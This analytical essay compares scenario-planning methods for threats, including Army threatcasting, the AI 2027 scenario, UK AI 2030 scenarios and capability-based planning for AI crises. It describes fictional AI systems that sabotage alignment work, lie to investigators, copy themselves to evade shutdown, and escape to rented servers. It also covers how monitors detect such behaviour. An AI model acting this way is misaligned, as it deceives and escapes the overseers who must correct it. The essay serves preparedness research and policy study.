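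In the third phase, backcasting, the group marks two kinds of event on a timeline from the present to the attack. A *gate* is an action defenders control that could disrupt the attack, reduce its harm or help people recover. A *flag* is an irreversible event outside their control that suggests this future is getting closer. The 2016 groups also set milestones for four and eight years ahead. Groups usually go through the second and third phases three or four times.

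In the last phase, the organisers look for patterns across all the stories. After the 2017 workshop, four researchers worked through the material separately for 30 days, so that no dominant personality would sway the others, and then met for a day to argue about the results.

The scenarios are deliberately set ten years ahead. Most participants' current bosses, projects and governments will be gone by then, so participants have less to defend, but the world will still be similar enough to today's that they don't need to rely on pure science fiction.

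### From one event to gates and flags

In 2017, one group invented a character named Gill, a technology billionaire whose American team is building an AI system to distribute a city's electricity more efficiently. A childhood friend, the president of a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country, persuades Gill to move the team there. In 2027 the system comes online, and the researchers discover that their hosts are using it to direct a robot army, which attacks a neighbouring country's infrastructure. The friend has been passing the technology to the government. The team asks the United States for help while the army invades a second neighbour.

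The host country's main obstacle was that it had no experts in AI or robotics, so it needed Gill's team. It also had to build up its own research and find a manufacturer that would make the robots without raising suspicion. Defenders could have tried to block any of these steps.

The group proposed three gates. The first is for governments, universities and companies to work out which AI research could become a weapon and warn the people doing it. The second is for states to secure their infrastructure and build backups for critical systems. The third is to make AI research an open, collective effort that no single country or company controls. Vanatta and Johnson describe this last gate as aspirational.

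The first gate fits the story well, since a warning might have kept Gill at home. The third would have made the attack easier, because a country with money but no experts gains a lot when everybody publishes their AI research. None of the gates deals with the manufacturer, although the group had just named it as something the plot needed. Checking the gates against the list of necessary steps would have caught both problems.

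The flags are weaker still. They are strong economic incentives to develop AI, private companies that can match states in space and cyber operations, and a host country with plenty of money but few technical resources. The first and last were already true in 2017, so they could not serve as warnings.

### The refrigerators and the missing spare part

A story from the 2016 workshop shows more of the attacker's planning. It takes place in 2025 and follows Mike, who supervises deliveries near a port in Brooklyn. Smart refrigerators across New York suddenly order milk. The delivery software sends its trucks to the profitable orders and delays everything else, including a spare part for the port's radiation scanners. Two of the scanners have broken, so the port instead checks a fraction of the containers by hand. A dirty bomb gets through in one of the containers and explodes near the port, killing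 Mike and many others.

The attackers had paid a port worker to tell them when scanners failed, entered the delivery network through a small business, and hired a *botnet*, a network of hijacked devices, in this case millions of refrigerators. They needed the scanners to stay broken, and the botnet was only one way to ensure that. A spare detector at the port, or a rule that containers wait until a scanner works, would have defeated them however they delayed the delivery.

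Johnson's combined list of actions for the Army contains neither, though it does include an encryption standard for critical infrastructure, a national centre where anyone could report cyber threats, and an AI fact checker that scores information by how likely it is to be true. The item closest to the spare detector is a milestone about working out the need for "local redundancies" in transport and other systems. In the story's aftermath, the government sets security standards for supply chains, but these would not have put a spare detector at the port either.

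### What had happened by December 2026

No dirty bomb has gone off in New York, but parts of the story soon came true. In October 2016, two months after the workshop, attackers used hijacked cameras and video recorders to knock Twitter, Netflix and other websites offline for much of a day. In June 2017, Russian military hackers used a small Ukrainian software company to spread malware that stopped port terminals around the world, including one in New Jersey. The groups had a basis for predicting such attacks. A supply-chain expert had told the workshop how thieves reached the retailer Target through a heating contractor, so the groups already knew that small suppliers were a way in.

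The workshop's other big theme was false data that misleads people and machines into acting. Johnson's example was a 2013 hoax in which hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced an explosion at the White House, briefly wiping $136 billion off the US stock market. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, also briefly pushed share prices down.

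The flags and milestones did less well.

| Listed in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Flag: an election hack makes people question the result | Russian agents stole Democratic Party emails, and the leaks began before the workshop met |
| Flag: the US cancels its Pacific and North American trade agreements | It left the Pacific agreement in 2017 and replaced the other with a similar one in 2020 |
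| Flag: the US drops net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike | Regulators repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a court struck it down in 2025 |
| Flag: a global recession | The pandemic caused one in 2020 |
| Flag: the EU abolishes its privacy laws | A stricter privacy law took effect in 2018 |
| Milestone for 2020: an encryption standard for connected devices | The US standards agency published one for small devices in 2025 |
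| Milestone for 2020: minimum ratios of human backup in automated systems | The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems but sets no ratio |
| Milestone for 2024: a government digital identity | Some US states put driving licences on phones, but there was no single national system |

Several flags came up, and it is hard to see what anyone should have concluded from them. A flag is useful only if it is more likely to appear when the attack is on its way than when it is not. In odds, where F is the flag,

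odds of the attack after F = odds before × P(F | attack coming) / P(F | attack not coming).

A recession is fairly likely in any ten-year period, whether or not somebody is planning a dirty bomb, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and a recession hardly changes the odds of an attack. Net neutrality also failed the rule that a flag cannot be undone. In 2016, one team listed November 8th, the day of the US presidential election, as a flag without stating which result would matter. Another team thought the flags had already happened.

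The flags also had no dates or values attached, whereas the Environment Agency's planners knew which sea level would start which action on the Thames. One flag on the list was the hacking of "Pokemon Go", and nobody at West Point decided what the Army would do if it happened.

The predictions were most wrong about AI itself. According to notes from the discussion, the challenge of the next ten years would be "dumb AI or functional AI", built for specific tasks. The nine types of threat actor listed in the report, from vandals to states, are all people or organisations. By July 2026, AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems without any human attacker directing them. The 2017 groups had heard a talk on how to build AI without losing control of it, but in Gill's story the AI does as it is told, and the danger comes from the government that misuses it. The four themes that the organisers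 drew from the 2016 stories also leave out ransomware, which shut the largest US fuel pipeline for several days in 2021.

### Did anyone act on the recommendations?

Vanatta and Johnson proposed checking the stories' accuracy by asking whether the earliest flags had appeared on time and whether the gates had worked. In *Threatcasting in a Military Setting* (2020), they repeat the idea but report no such check. They acknowledge that the method's results "cannot be mathematically validated".

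Accounts of threatcasting describe what people did with the stories. An innovation lab at the technology company Cisco based an event on the refrigerator plot, and five new business or product ideas won funding there. The lab's director later told an interviewer that the lab had invested in six projects from its last three events and that two still existed. A trade association for supply-chain managers ran threatcasting sessions for its members. The Army Cyber Institute held another workshop to turn the findings into graphic novellas for soldiers.

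Cisco's funding is the best evidence that the 2016 workshop had any effect beyond the people who run workshops. But the ideas were commercial products, and nobody has shown that they made a port safer. The comics carried out one of the report's recommendations, which was to publicise the threats it had found. Johnson had expected the steps the Army could take by itself to be the easiest, and those are the ones with visible evidence of follow-up.

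No similar evidence links the larger recommendations to later action. The US standards agency eventually published an encryption standard for small devices, but it had started work on the problem before the workshop. The attack of October 2016 also gave it a much stronger reason to continue than the milk scenario did.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. Before publishing, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people.

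In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research, so each system speeds up work on the next. By September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at this research than any human. Agent-4 is also *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it quietly sabotages the work that might correct it. The safety team monitors Agent-4 with weaker AI models and tools that read its internal activity, and finds reasons for suspicion but no proof. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

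In October somebody leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The US government then sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In one ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, the successor wins the government's trust, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, a difference of only two members' votes.

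### The safeguards in the slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain takes several steps:

- It locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to write to each other in English.
- It brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which makes the team about five times as large.
- The researchers question isolated copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to an older model.
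- It trains a new model that reasons in readable English. This model speeds up AI research 20-fold, where Agent-4 managed 70-fold.
- The President moves rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%, so that it can afford to be slower.
- Committee members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so that none of them can secretly use it against the rest.

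The committee can order most of this in October 2027, but its options depend on what people arranged earlier. The members would have had nothing to vote on without monitoring that picked up the first signs and an employee willing to leak the memo. They also needed a safer model to go back to and outside experts who could understand the evidence within weeks. A government could start now on safeguards like whistleblower protection and a rule against deleting older models, even without knowing who will sit on the committee.

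Kokotajlo and colleagues say that neither ending is a recommendation and that they aimed to predict accurately. The second ending is partly backcasting, however. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that it was harder to write because the team was trying to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. The safeguards work in the story because the team needed them to, which is a reason to treat them as suggestions and look elsewhere for evidence that they would work.

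### What changed after publication

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) changes two of AI 2027's main assumptions and keeps its dates. OpenBrain has two American competitors, each only a month behind, and Agent-4, which accepted being shut down in the original, resists. The President still orders OpenBrain to turn it off, but Agent-4 has already arranged to have copies of itself elsewhere. A shutdown order is therefore a good safeguard only if it comes while the developer still holds every copy.

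This resembles the water planners' method of changing an input and rerunning the plan, except that a writer has to imagine the result. The scenario also changes some smaller assumptions, such as how competently the government responds, so it does not isolate the effect of the two main ones.

The team also kept checking its dates. When *AI 2027* came out, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI that matches people at most work, but their median estimates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first year with the story and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The team raised this figure to about 75% in July. The score on one coding test, for example, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against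 $18 billion. The team was grading its own predictions, but these had numbers and dates, so anyone could repeat the exercise, which is not possible with the flags from West Point.

The forecasts then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

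Three months later the forecasts changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put the world five months ahead of the story. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

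In February they had judged that this same measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was behind what the story predicted. A plan based on either judgment would have looked wrong within a year.

The change also affects decision points. A safeguard that takes 18 months to set up, like the law and inspectors in the earlier example, would have had to start by June 2026 to work by December 2027. At that point, Kokotajlo's last published median for a less demanding milestone, the replacement of software engineers, was still two years away. A government that followed the best-known forecasters closely and waited for them to sound urgent would have started at least five months too late.

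### Does the detail help or mislead?

Every added detail makes a story less probable, because all of it has to happen. For any two events, P(A and B) can never be greater than P(A). Yet details often make a story easier to believe, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one of their experiments, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, while others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The average answers were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break with an invasion.

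The refrigerator plot has about eight steps. If each has a 70% chance of following from those before it, the chance of the whole plot happening is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. A reader who finds every step believable may well estimate a much higher chance. The people who run threatcasting also want their stories to be gripping. Vanatta and Johnson turned to four-page comics because senior officers did not have time to read the reports. The comics are a sensible way to get attention, but they don't help an officer judge how likely the attack is.

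A safeguard may be worth having even if the exact story is improbable, because it may also stop attacks that nobody wrote down. Suppose attackers could delay the spare part in ten equally likely ways, one of which uses refrigerators. Securing every refrigerator in New York would remove at most a tenth of the risk from a delayed repair, and less if the attackers switched to another method. Keeping a spare detector at the port would remove nearly all of that risk. The story's low probability is therefore a strong objection only to safeguards that depend on its details.

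The organisers reply that no single story matters and that they look for themes across all of them. This helps less than it seems to, because the stories are not independent. A theme that recurs in 14 stories may only reflect the choice of speakers. Supply chains, for example, came up often in 2016, when the organisers had invited a supply-chain expert to give one of the seven talks.

The better defence of detailed stories is that people who write them notice steps and responsibilities that a general description leaves out. In one story from the 2016 workshop, attackers take over robots that hospitals use to manage pain, and the US drug regulator strongly recommends switching them off. The hospitals cannot cope, because they no longer have the trained staff or enough drugs to do the work themselves. The ability to shut the system down is therefore a complete safeguard only if there is also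 a plan for who will look after the patients. The participants also found that the Army could defend very little of what the attackers in their stories targeted, and that companies and local government would have to do most of the work.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, listed the opinions he changed while working on it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did. The events of 2026 fit that prediction, but he based it partly on how fast AI was improving at coding, which he could have noticed without writing a story.

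Detailed stories can also be accurate. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario of the years up to 2026 that anticipated US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a garbled but basically reasonable history of the period. But this one success became well known because it was a success, and nobody has counted the detailed scenarios from 2021 that were wrong.

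Neither team reports having compared safeguards developed with and without stories. A test could give two groups the same threat, have only one of them write stories, and ask independent experts which group's safeguards would stop more kinds of attack. Until someone runs such a test, planners can remove the details from a story one at a time and keep the safeguards that still make sense. In *AI 2027*, for example, AI reasoning that people can read is useful whatever the year and whoever sits on the committee, but a slowdown by OpenBrain alone fails if a rival is one month behind and does not stop.

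The group's own proposals have moved in the same direction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's July 2026 plan, which calls for a deal between the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. In November, Lifland and colleagues wanted every company in the industry to pause first, with the international agreement to follow.

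## The UK's AI Scenarios 2030 and the capabilities a government would need

The threatcasting groups generated their scenarios by rolling dice, and the *AI 2027* team wrote theirs by repeatedly asking what would happen next. A government that wants many departments to plan with the same scenarios needs a method that outsiders can check. In 2023 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the UK government on scientific evidence, listed the combinations of five uncertainties about AI, discarded the incoherent ones and wrote up five of the rest. It revised the set in June 2026. The scenarios describe what the world might be like in 2030, but officials still have to work out what a government would need to be able to do in it. In August 2026 a small research team tried to work this out using *capability-based planning*, in which planners start from many scenarios and identify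 the abilities that would be needed in most of them.

### From 32 combinations to five

GO-Science prepared the first set of scenarios for the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit, but the government didn't publish it until April 2025. Staff consulted more than 70 experts and identified 27 factors that were both important and hard to predict (GO-Science, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, 2025). They grouped these into five *critical uncertainties*: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes for 2030. For control, these were AI run mainly by big companies and AI open to almost anyone. Together, the outcomes can be combined into 32 (2⁵) possible worlds.

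GO-Science cut the number down using *morphological analysis*, a technique the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. The analyst lists the variables that describe a problem and the values each can take, then looks for pairs of values that cannot sensibly occur together. Ruling out a pair also rules out every combination that contains it. With five two-way uncertainties, each pair appears in eight of the 32 worlds, because the other three uncertainties can each take either value (2³ = 8).

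The method saves more work as the problem grows. If *n* variables have *v* values each, there are *vⁿ* combinations but only *v*² × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of values. Ten variables with five values each make 9,765,625 combinations, which would take one person more than 18 years to read at one a minute without a break. They make only 1,125 pairs, which a group of experts could review in a few days. Rejecting a pair rules out all 390,625 combinations that contain it.

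GO-Science's problem was small, with 40 pairs to judge and only 32 combinations, so reading every combination would have been quicker. Judging pairs does at least give a reason for each rejection. The analysis left 13 worlds, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

Filtering scenarios by plausibility is risky for anyone planning against a catastrophe. The experts thought heavy use of AI was most plausible alongside safe AI, because people and businesses avoid systems they don't trust, and none of the five chosen scenarios combined heavy use with poor safety. But an AI system that nobody can control could do the most damage in that kind of world, where it might already be running power grids and banks. GO-Science added a scenario with this combination in 2026.

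GO-Science had also deliberately left out mostly favourable futures, so that officials would have problems to solve. This affected its advice on international cooperation. It called stronger cooperation a "low regret" action because the problems in every scenario were harder to manage without it, but no scenario scored above 3 for cooperation on its scale from 1 to 5. The 2026 set does include a highly cooperative world, in which allies agree on safety standards but struggle to confirm that other countries follow them. An official working backwards from that world would want a way to verify compliance, which is easy to miss if no scenario includes an agreement to verify.

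### How the 2023 scenarios compare with events

The government did not publish the 2023 scenarios until 2025, and each included turning points for that year. Some of these occurred. In "AI Wild West", authoritarian states begin selling capable AI services worldwide at low prices. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and China has since led in *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and alter. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a war disrupts the supply of chips and pushes open-source developers towards models that need less computing power. DeepSeek released its cheap open models without such a war, but after US export controls had cut it off from the best chips.

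Other turning points in the scenarios did not happen. In "AI Disappoints", investment collapses and there is a brief financial crisis, but the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", developers turn to narrow systems for particular industries, but in reality they built general-purpose agents.

GO-Science had warned that the real future would probably mix elements of all five scenarios, which makes the set hard to prove wrong. The clearest failure is the lowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", in which AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close human oversight. AI passed that scenario in less than three years. By June 2026, GO-Science was describing real systems that worked with high autonomy and outperformed experts in some fields.

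The scenarios were also wrong about whose AI systems would pose some of the dangers. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", agents released by open-source developers hijack other people's data and computers in the late 2020s, but the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the largest commercial developers. In "AI Wild West", criminals adapt open-source models for phishing and identity theft, but the best-known case of 2025 was a Chinese spying campaign that used Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, to automate 80–90% of the work. A government that had used these scenarios to decide whom to watch would have paid too little attention to the big companies.

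### The 2026 revision

For the new set, GO-Science made job losses a separate uncertainty, bringing the total to six, and rewrote all the narratives. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores them as follows, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | AI capability | Access | Security | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
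| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These numbers are rough labels. Slow Burn, for example, gets a 2 for access in an annex but a 3 in the narrative. They are also relative to what GO-Science thinks possible by 2030, so even a 1 for AI capability means much better systems than those of 2026. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all computer code.

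Take-Off is the closest of the five scenarios to *AI 2027*. From 2029 the leading AI systems outperform experts at almost every mental task. They control critical systems and have hidden goals that they picked up during training, but the people in charge dismiss warnings because they are racing China. Loss of control also occurs in Open Frontier, where AI progress slows after 2028. In that scenario, rogue systems coordinate large numbers of copies of themselves, accumulate resources and evade shutdown. Officials who are confident that progress will slow therefore still have a reason to prepare for loss of control.

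GO-Science deliberately gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It also assumes no new UK government policy, so that officials can add a proposal to each scenario and see what changes. Augmented Growth does not quite follow this rule. The parties that have agreed on safety standards in that scenario include the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs, so the British government must have helped to negotiate those standards. An official testing a proposal for such an agreement would be adding it to a scenario where it had already succeeded.

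### What departments have done with the scenarios

GO-Science recommends three exercises: working backwards from a preferred future, testing a policy in all five scenarios, and adding a shock, such as safety checks that turn out not to work. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) repeats this advice for civil servants. GO-Science says departments widely used the 2023 scenarios to test their policies, but it does not name any policy that changed as a result.

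Its one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which took Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and asked what each would mean for patients, staff and the care system. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry to check whether the results were credible. The aim was to find weak points in current strategies and identify actions that would hold up in several futures. GO-Science explains the method but reports no decision that followed.

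The department treated advanced AI as certain and so dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. A health service that plans only for powerful AI doesn't consider what happens if it cuts staff and the technology then falls short. Leaving out Open Frontier is perhaps worse, since in that scenario attackers frequently use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, which could include hospitals. GO-Science had chosen the five scenarios to cover a wide range, and the department lost a good part of that range by keeping only three.

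The 2023 narratives each ended with implications for policy. One was that governments should make sure developers design ways to recall and contain a dangerous model well before anyone needs them. The 2026 narratives end instead with an outlook to 2040, so departments have to work out the safeguards themselves.

### From scenarios to a list

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing step in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They object to the UK's ranking of national risks by likelihood and impact. The national assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year, including many of the AI dangers that people worry about. They argue that it is easier to say what a crisis would demand than how likely it is. For example, if an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented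 servers, somebody has to notice, one agency has to be in charge, and that agency needs the legal power to have the servers switched off.

The team collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, it asked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario for each combination of answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether only a few organisations have the dangerous AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. If several scenarios fitted, the team took the most severe. Three questions give eight combinations, so four classes should give 32 scenarios. The paper's ratings cover 28 and another part of its analysis covers 29, so the team evidently did not find a scenario for every combination.

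It then listed 65 government capabilities. Each is something a state can do to a particular target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make the ability to cut off an AI system that people are already using. A rater takes one government capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for it?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government improvise it in time?
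- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores *effectiveness* and *side effects* ("externalities" in the paper) from 1 to 3. For effectiveness, 1 means no noticeable difference and 3 means changing the course of the crisis. For side effects, 1 means only money and effort are spent, and 3 means harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

### Rating one power in one crisis

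This example applies the steps from Mengesha and colleagues to a government's power to order a cloud company to switch off a customer's servers in the escaped-model crisis. The timetable and ratings below are invented.

| Time | What has happened | Is there a need? | Would the government know, and agree to act? | Would the order reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The model copies itself to rented servers | Yes | No | Yes |
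| Day 2 | The developer notices and tells the government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Day 4 | The model is still on the same servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Day 6 | It has also rented servers abroad | Yes | Yes | In part |

The rater finds the earliest row with three clear yeses, which is day 2, and imagines a well-meaning government using the power then. Every copy is on the rented servers, so the rater scores effectiveness as 3. The power is necessary if the cloud company would refuse to cut off a paying customer without an order. Other businesses share the machines and would lose service for a few days, so the rater scores side effects as 2.

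The rater judges whether a government could improvise the power by day 4, the last point before delay makes things worse. A government that learned of the escape on day 2 would have two days to find a legal basis, identify the servers and serve the order. That is probably too little time, so the power fails the deployable gate and the government would have to prepare it in advance.

Mengesha and colleagues offer five rules for deciding which government capabilities to prioritise. One is to assume that the crisis is a global catastrophe that does not threaten human survival.

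| Rule | What counts | Does the power to switch off servers count? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Effectiveness of 2 or 3, side effects of 1 or 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of 1 or 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of 2 or 3, side effects of 1 | No, other customers lose service |
| No substitute | Necessary, with effectiveness of 2 or 3 | Yes |
| Worst case | As above, in scenarios that threaten human survival | No, the crisis is not severe enough |

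The team repeats this for every scenario and ranks the government capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one counts. A planner can switch rules without redoing the ratings.

Small changes to the scenario alter the result. If the developer says nothing until day 6, the order reaches only some of the copies, effectiveness falls to 2 and the power is no longer decisive. If the cloud company would switch off the servers when asked, the power is no longer necessary. Raters have to write down assumptions like these so that a second rater can see where they disagree, but neither rater can learn from this how a real cloud company would behave.

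### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and says it treats the results as tentative. Two kinds of coordination, mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios (about one in 28). Cutting off AI systems already in use came first under that rule, with 32% (about nine in 28). Coordination seems to help in nearly every crisis but rarely to be decisive.

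Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking holds up, a government could act before it has agreed on how much risk to accept. However, some agreement between the rankings is built in, because all five rules require an effectiveness of at least 2, and anything that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule automatically passes the no-regret rule.

One of the rating conventions may also favour coordination. When rating a capability, raters assume that whatever has to happen before it in the response is missing and whatever comes after it is in place. They therefore rate coordination as if the power to switch off servers already exists and only needs somebody to use it, but rate that power as if nobody is coordinating.

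The most demanding loss-of-control scenario required 12 of the 13 government capabilities at once, whereas responding to biological attacks required few. If each of the 12 works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.9¹², or 28%. Making one of them perfect raises this only to 31%. For the whole response to succeed 90% of the time, each capability would have to work about 99% of the time.

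That result is alarming, but it assumes that the response fails completely if any one of the 12 capabilities is missing. In a real crisis, a government that switched off half the copies of a runaway system but failed to find the rest might still gain a useful week.

The ratings indicate that in 62% of the pairings of a government capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the state would need the capability but could not put it together in time, compared with 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. This ordering is plausible, since states already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres but have never had to retrieve an escaped AI model.

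The team recommends two cheap measures. Governments should name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and check their working relationships with the AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators that would have to help. Historical evidence supports these measures better than the ratings do. Mengesha and colleagues cite research from Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, rather than having them in place beforehand, as they needed to. The UK's National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 types of emergency response in 2026, is well suited to this work. But the team found no body responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments.

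It also compared its scenarios with GO-Science's five worlds. Every scenario could happen in at least two of the worlds, and the team concludes that the resulting demand is no-regret under the government's own view of the future. But only 14% of the scenarios fit Slow Burn. If that world comes about, the government will have paid for a lot that it never uses, and its regret in the water planners' sense could be large. The no-regret rule doesn't account for this because it ignores financial cost. A measure with no other downside gets the best possible score for side effects, however expensive it is.

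### What happened to the American list

The United States had already derived a list of government capabilities from scenarios after September 11, 2001. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the process. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 planning scenarios, including a nuclear bomb, an anthrax attack, a pandemic and an earthquake. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed more than 1,600 tasks the scenarios would require, identified about 300 as critical, and grouped those into 36 "target capabilities" such as search and rescue. DHS considered the consequences of each event rather than its probability.

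Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. Mengesha and colleagues use this as a warning that an unbalanced set of scenarios will produce an unbalanced list of capabilities. Some state and local officials had the same worry at the time. But GAO found less imbalance than one might expect. Thirty of the 36 target capabilities were useful for natural disasters and accidents as well as terrorism, because these events create many of the same needs, such as hospital care for the injured.

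AI crises may overlap less in the capabilities they require. In the pilot, four government capabilities came up only in scenarios that threaten human survival: the ability to cut off computing power, models, AI systems in use and infrastructure. If the team had left those scenarios out as too far-fetched, the list would still have included coordination but none of these four. A skewed set of scenarios is most likely to miss capabilities that only a few kinds of crisis require.

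The Council had left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it thought the response to them was already well tested. In August 2005, seven weeks after the date on GAO's report, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans. A flood scenario might not have helped much, since the set already included a major hurricane and the list already included search and rescue. The list set out the capabilities the country needed, but someone still had to check whether the country had them. GAO's *Emergency Management* reported in June 2008 that DHS had not finished an inventory of the federal government's response capabilities. The AI pilot has the same gap, since it describes what a competent government would need and leaves an audit of any actual government for later.

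Lists like this also last a long time. The government later replaced the 37 target capabilities in DHS's 2007 version with "core capabilities", of which there are now 32. The *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches all 37 to the new scheme, although a few fit awkwardly. This supports Mengesha and colleagues' complaint that scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping American planning after the threats had changed.

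The AI pilot could copy one feature of the newer scheme. *Core Capability Development Sheets* (2020), from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, gives communities a standard target sentence with blanks for the numbers, beginning with the time allowed. Officials can run an exercise to test a target such as "within 48 hours, switch off every server that a named customer rents", whereas a yes on the deployable gate is only an opinion.

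### The pandemic the UK prepared for

An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. As Mengesha and colleagues recount, the UK was right to treat a pandemic as a serious danger, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that people spread without having symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Asking people who feel ill to stay at home can do a lot against a disease with noticeable symptoms, but if people who feel well are spreading it, the country needs to test them in large numbers and trace their contacts.

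Capability-based planning could have caught this, but only if planners had asked the right questions. A rater given a typical influenza scenario might well have marked mass testing as unnecessary. Without predicting a coronavirus, planners could have asked whether people can spread the disease before they feel ill, and written one scenario for each answer. The same rater would then have marked mass testing as necessary in the scenario where people can spread it before feeling ill.

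The AI pilot could repeat the mistake. Its three questions about biological attacks are whether somebody intends the harm, whether that person has permission to use the AI, and how many people have access to it. None is about the disease, although how it spreads determines whether masks, vaccines or quarantine will work. The team could pick diseases that spread in different ways when it writes the scenarios, but the method doesn't require it to.

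### Hidden weights, and when to start

Mengesha and colleagues chose not to weight their scenarios by likelihood, but they acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in their library still acts as a weighting. In the earlier example, splitting misuse into three futures put licensing ahead of the other AI policies in much the same way. A planner can reduce this problem by reading the results for each scenario class separately, as the pilot also does, but then has to decide which class matters most.

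More raters would help with a different problem, the small number of ratings. The full table has 1,820 pairings, and each can require five judgements. The team tried using language models for some of the rating, but warns that someone must first check them against human experts. Even a large panel would be guessing about things no state has tried, such as shutting down a runaway AI system in several countries at once.

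The method also leaves out timing. It can show that the power to switch off servers needs preparation, but it has no triggers for starting that preparation. The deployable gate does identify the measures for which timing matters. For each measure that fails the gate, planners could estimate the lead time and then set a trigger, as the water planners do, starting with the measures that take longest to prepare.

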